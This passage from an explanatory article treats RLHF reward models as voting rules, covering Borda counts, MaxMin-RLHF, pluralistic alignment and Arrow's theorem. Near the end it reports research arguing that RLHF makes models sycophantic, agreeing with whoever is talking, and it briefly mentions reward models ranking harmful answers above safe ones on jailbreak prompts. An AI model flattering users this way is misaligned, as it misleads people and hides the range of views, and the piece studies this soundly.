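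C affects the result even though no labeler ranked it first. If C is removed, A beats B 55 to 45, although no labeler has changed their mind about A or B. The Borda count therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how its members rank A and B. The Stanford textbook uses the same name for a related condition on choice probabilities. The Bradley–Terry formula always satisfies the textbook's condition, but fitting the formula to people who disagree can violate the voting condition.

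The winner also depends on how often labelers compare each pair. If they compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the fitted model puts A first. Whoever chooses which answers to show labelers can therefore change the winner without changing any labeler's vote, and would probably not notice.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count whenever hidden context affects the choices. Hidden context is anything that influences a labeler's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity, mood or instructions. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

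Their main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. Suppose that information is worth 10 to the 20% of students who are poor and −1 to the other 80%. It is worth 1.2 on average, but it loses 80% of its comparisons, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. Casper and colleagues gave a similar example in which labelers overlooked the value of an action, whereas here every student judges correctly what is best for them.

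Siththaranjan and colleagues also found when averaging is harmless. If people's valuations vary around the average independently and in the same way for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by average value. This is the best defense of a single reward model, and it covers differences of taste that are about as large for one answer as for another. It fails for the grants, where one answer matters a great deal to a few people. A different training method wouldn't fix this, because the team proved that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone.

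Borda voting also gives labelers a reason to lie. If A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls, and just over 35 of 100 labelers lying this way is enough to make A win. Contractors with no stake in the product are unlikely to organize this, but users who give feedback on a public chatbot might.

To detect disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one number. The range is wide when labelers disagree and, unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, stays wide however much data there is. They tested this on Anthropic's comparison data, half of which labelers had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, while helpfulness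 accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%. They tested only reward models, not finished chatbots. Using these low-end scores when people disagree would favor answers that nobody dislikes much, so this method is also a kind of voting rule.

### Choosing a rule on purpose

If a reward model already works as a voting rule, its developers could choose the rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that they should, using tools from social choice theory. The paper came out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, and its 12 authors include computer scientists, philosophers and a mathematician, as well as Lambert.

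They propose two places to apply an explicit rule. In the first version, several labelers rank the same answers, a voting rule combines their rankings, and the reward model trains on the result. This costs more, since five labelers at the rate AlpacaFarm paid would cost $1,500 per thousand comparisons, instead of $300 for one. In the second version, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate any answer. Developers then simulate a population that resembles the people affected and combine the predicted ratings, which they could do each time a user asks a question. The simulation has to be accurate, though, and Santurkar and colleagues got only modest improvements when they prompted models to answer as members of particular groups.

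The choice of voting rule can change which option wins. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options. C wins under the Borda count, A wins under instant runoff (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices), and B wins under ranked pairs.

They suggest choosing a voting rule by the faults that matter most for chatbots, such as sensitivity to near-copies, which voting theorists call clones. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins a vote that counts only first choices. Under the Borda count, adding a clone can instead help the original option win. In the example above, every labeler ranked C directly below B, as they might if C were a slightly worse wording of B, and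 including C made B win. Language models write many near-copies, so clones could often change the result under these two rules, but not under ranked pairs.

Some rules for combining ratings are also harder to manipulate by lying. If three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The person who chose 3 can pull the average down to 4 by claiming 0, but the median stays at 6.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, chose a rule that protects whoever is worst off. They first proved what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. For each group $u$, they measured the gap between the ordinary RLHF policy and a policy trained only for that group, judged by the group's own reward. The gap is at least

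$$\frac{\lambda\,\epsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the labelers, and $\epsilon_u$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of the other groups. $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ are constants that describe the models. Shrinking a group from half the labelers to 5% nearly doubles the bound. A stronger penalty lowers the bound because it keeps every policy close to the starting model.

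The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features and that the group's preferences are distinctive enough to make $\epsilon_u$ positive. "Impossibility" is a strong word for the result, because no single policy, whatever its reward, can be ideal for two groups that want opposite things. The theorem's more useful finding is that small groups with unusual preferences lose the most.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each group and looked for the policy that does best for the group it serves worst:

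$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The method assigns each labeler to the reward model that best fits their choices, retrains each reward model on the labelers assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This requires no prior information about who belongs to which group. During reinforcement learning, each PPO update tries to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

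In the experiments, GPT-4 played labelers from two groups with different preferences. With equal numbers of each, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the minority fell to 42%, worse than guessing. On one set of preferences, the minority preferred the answers of a policy trained on the lopsided data to the starting model's answers 45% of the time, compared with 56% for the max–min policy. The majority also did slightly better with the max–min policy. This evidence is thin, because each comparison used 50 test prompts and GPT-4 was the judge. The researchers also knew that there were two groups, whereas nobody knows how many groups the public contains. In a smaller test, one group wanted cheerful movie reviews and the other wanted short ones, but a review can be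 both, so the preferences didn't really conflict.

### Three meanings of pluralism

Developers who want a model to serve people who disagree still need to decide what it should do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three goals, and its terms have become common in work presented at the pluralistic alignment workshops. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers, and is named after the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model can take on a particular perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population would.

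If 55% of a country thinks euthanasia should be legal, the first model would set out both positions, the second would argue whichever one the user asks for, and the third, the distributional model, would say yes 55% of the time. The distributional model would be useful for simulating a survey but would be a strange adviser, since two people with the same question could get opposite answers by chance. The paper reports evidence that standard alignment methods may reduce distributional pluralism, which fits what Santurkar and colleagues had found in text-davinci-003.

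*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a claim of pluralism can be tested only if it also specifies whose judgments define success, such as those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. A model could match Americans in general very well but match Americans over 65 badly.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, designed a rule for distributional pluralism that needs no group labels. The goal is that if 45% of people rank an answer first, the policy should write it about 45% of the time. Comparisons don't record first choices, but they do limit them. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every other answer, so the share who rank it first can't be larger than its worst head-to-head result. Write $u_i$ for that worst result. The policy gives answer $i$ the probability

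$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the example with three answers, A's worst result is 0.55, B's is 0.45 and C's is 0, so the policy writes A 55% of the time, B 45% and C never. The rule recovers the labelers' shares exactly here, but it can't always do so. Kim and colleagues prove that with 20 possible answers, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee every group more than a tenth of its proportional share.

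Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, because no method can write answers in proportion to their support and also always write the one that wins every head-to-head vote. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional to majority. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, ordinary RLHF's recommendations beat a random pick 78% of the time but left out at least one group's favorite entirely. The proportional rule's recommendations beat one 60% of the time and, on average, gave every group at least 49% of its share. With a 3-billion-parameter language model and simulated labelers, the gains over DPO were clear in a test on answer style and small in one on expertise. The team calls these results initial evidence.

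The table applies each approach to the three answers. The max–min calculation uses assumed values of 1, 0.5 and 0 for each person's first, second and last choices, and omits the KL penalty.

| Approach | What the model writes | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borda count, as in RLHF | B always | 45% | 0% |
| Head-to-head majority | A always | 55% | 45% |
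| Max–min | A a third of the time, B two thirds | 48% | 15% |
| Proportional | A 55% of the time, B 45% | 51% | 25% |
| Personalized | A for its supporters, B for the rest | 100% | 0% |

The max–min result would be the same if the split were 99 to 1, because the rule does not depend on group size. It would protect any small minority, including one with repugnant views, so somebody has to decide which groups count. The proportional rule depends only on people's first choices. More than half the time it produces A, the last choice of 45% of people, even though everyone could live with B.

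### Arrow's theorem and other objections

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options must either break one of three reasonable conditions or be a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always decides. The rule must produce a consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. And the group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how each person ranks those two options, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

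Replacing the Borda count therefore won't remove every oddity. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is to relax independence of irrelevant alternatives. Some rules still handle clones or lying better than others. The theorem concerns rankings, and numerical ratings carry more information. But ratings only help if one person's 80 means the same as another's, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that even the same person's 80 often changes meaning from one rating to the next. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents the theory as a way to find failures in how methods combine feedback and to handle disagreement explicitly, neither of which requires a perfect rule.

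Group labels are another weak point. In PRISM, characteristics such as age, religion and region had some connection with what people talked about, but only 11% of the statistical relationships that Kirk and colleagues tested were significant. People of different backgrounds often asked nearly the same question, and people who asked the same question still wanted different answers. A model tuned to "Democrats" or "Africans" would satisfy many of them poorly, and might produce a caricature of the group, as text-davinci-003 did. MaxMin-RLHF avoids the labels by learning groups from people's choices, but the researchers still choose the number of groups.

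Personalization avoids combining preferences, and it does much better than the alternatives in the table. It works well for things like tone, length and level of detail, where one user's choice doesn't affect anyone else. But the table only accounts for the user. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may want things that harm them or conflict with other people's interests. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model that adapts to its user's opinions could increase polarization. Conitzer and colleagues consider building a separate system for each group. They note, however, that a government may need one system for everybody, and that systems with different goals could conflict.

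A voting rule also can't control what happens once a conversation starts. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that RLHF makes models agree with whoever is talking to them, so a model that represents many views across a population may still show each person only their own view. Tests that used prompts to pressure two leading models found some evidence of this. Users then rate their conversations, and the ratings become training data for the next model.

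Written principles are the main alternative to votes on answers. People who would choose different answers to a question about euthanasia might agree that a chatbot should describe both positions fairly. Principles are also public, so people can argue about them, whereas nobody can read the voting rule inside a reward model. But somebody still has to write the principles and settle conflicts between them. Conitzer and colleagues note that the team behind Constitutional AI described its choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and made for research purposes. They suggest treating each principle as a voter that ranks the possible answers, then combining the rankings with a social choice rule. People could vote on the list of principles beforehand.

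Anthropic tried something like that last step in its 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to write principles for a language model. This is very different from combining labelers' comparisons by a chosen rule, and it is unclear whether any company has done that for a released model. The experiments with MaxMin-RLHF and the proportional rule used small open models. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that standard deployment pipelines reward one coherent pattern of answers because companies want consistent products that are easy to scale, and that this smooths over disagreement unless an institution commits to preserving it. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company had changed its rule, since the company would not have to tell anyone and the reward models and comparisons that would reveal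 the change are mostly private.
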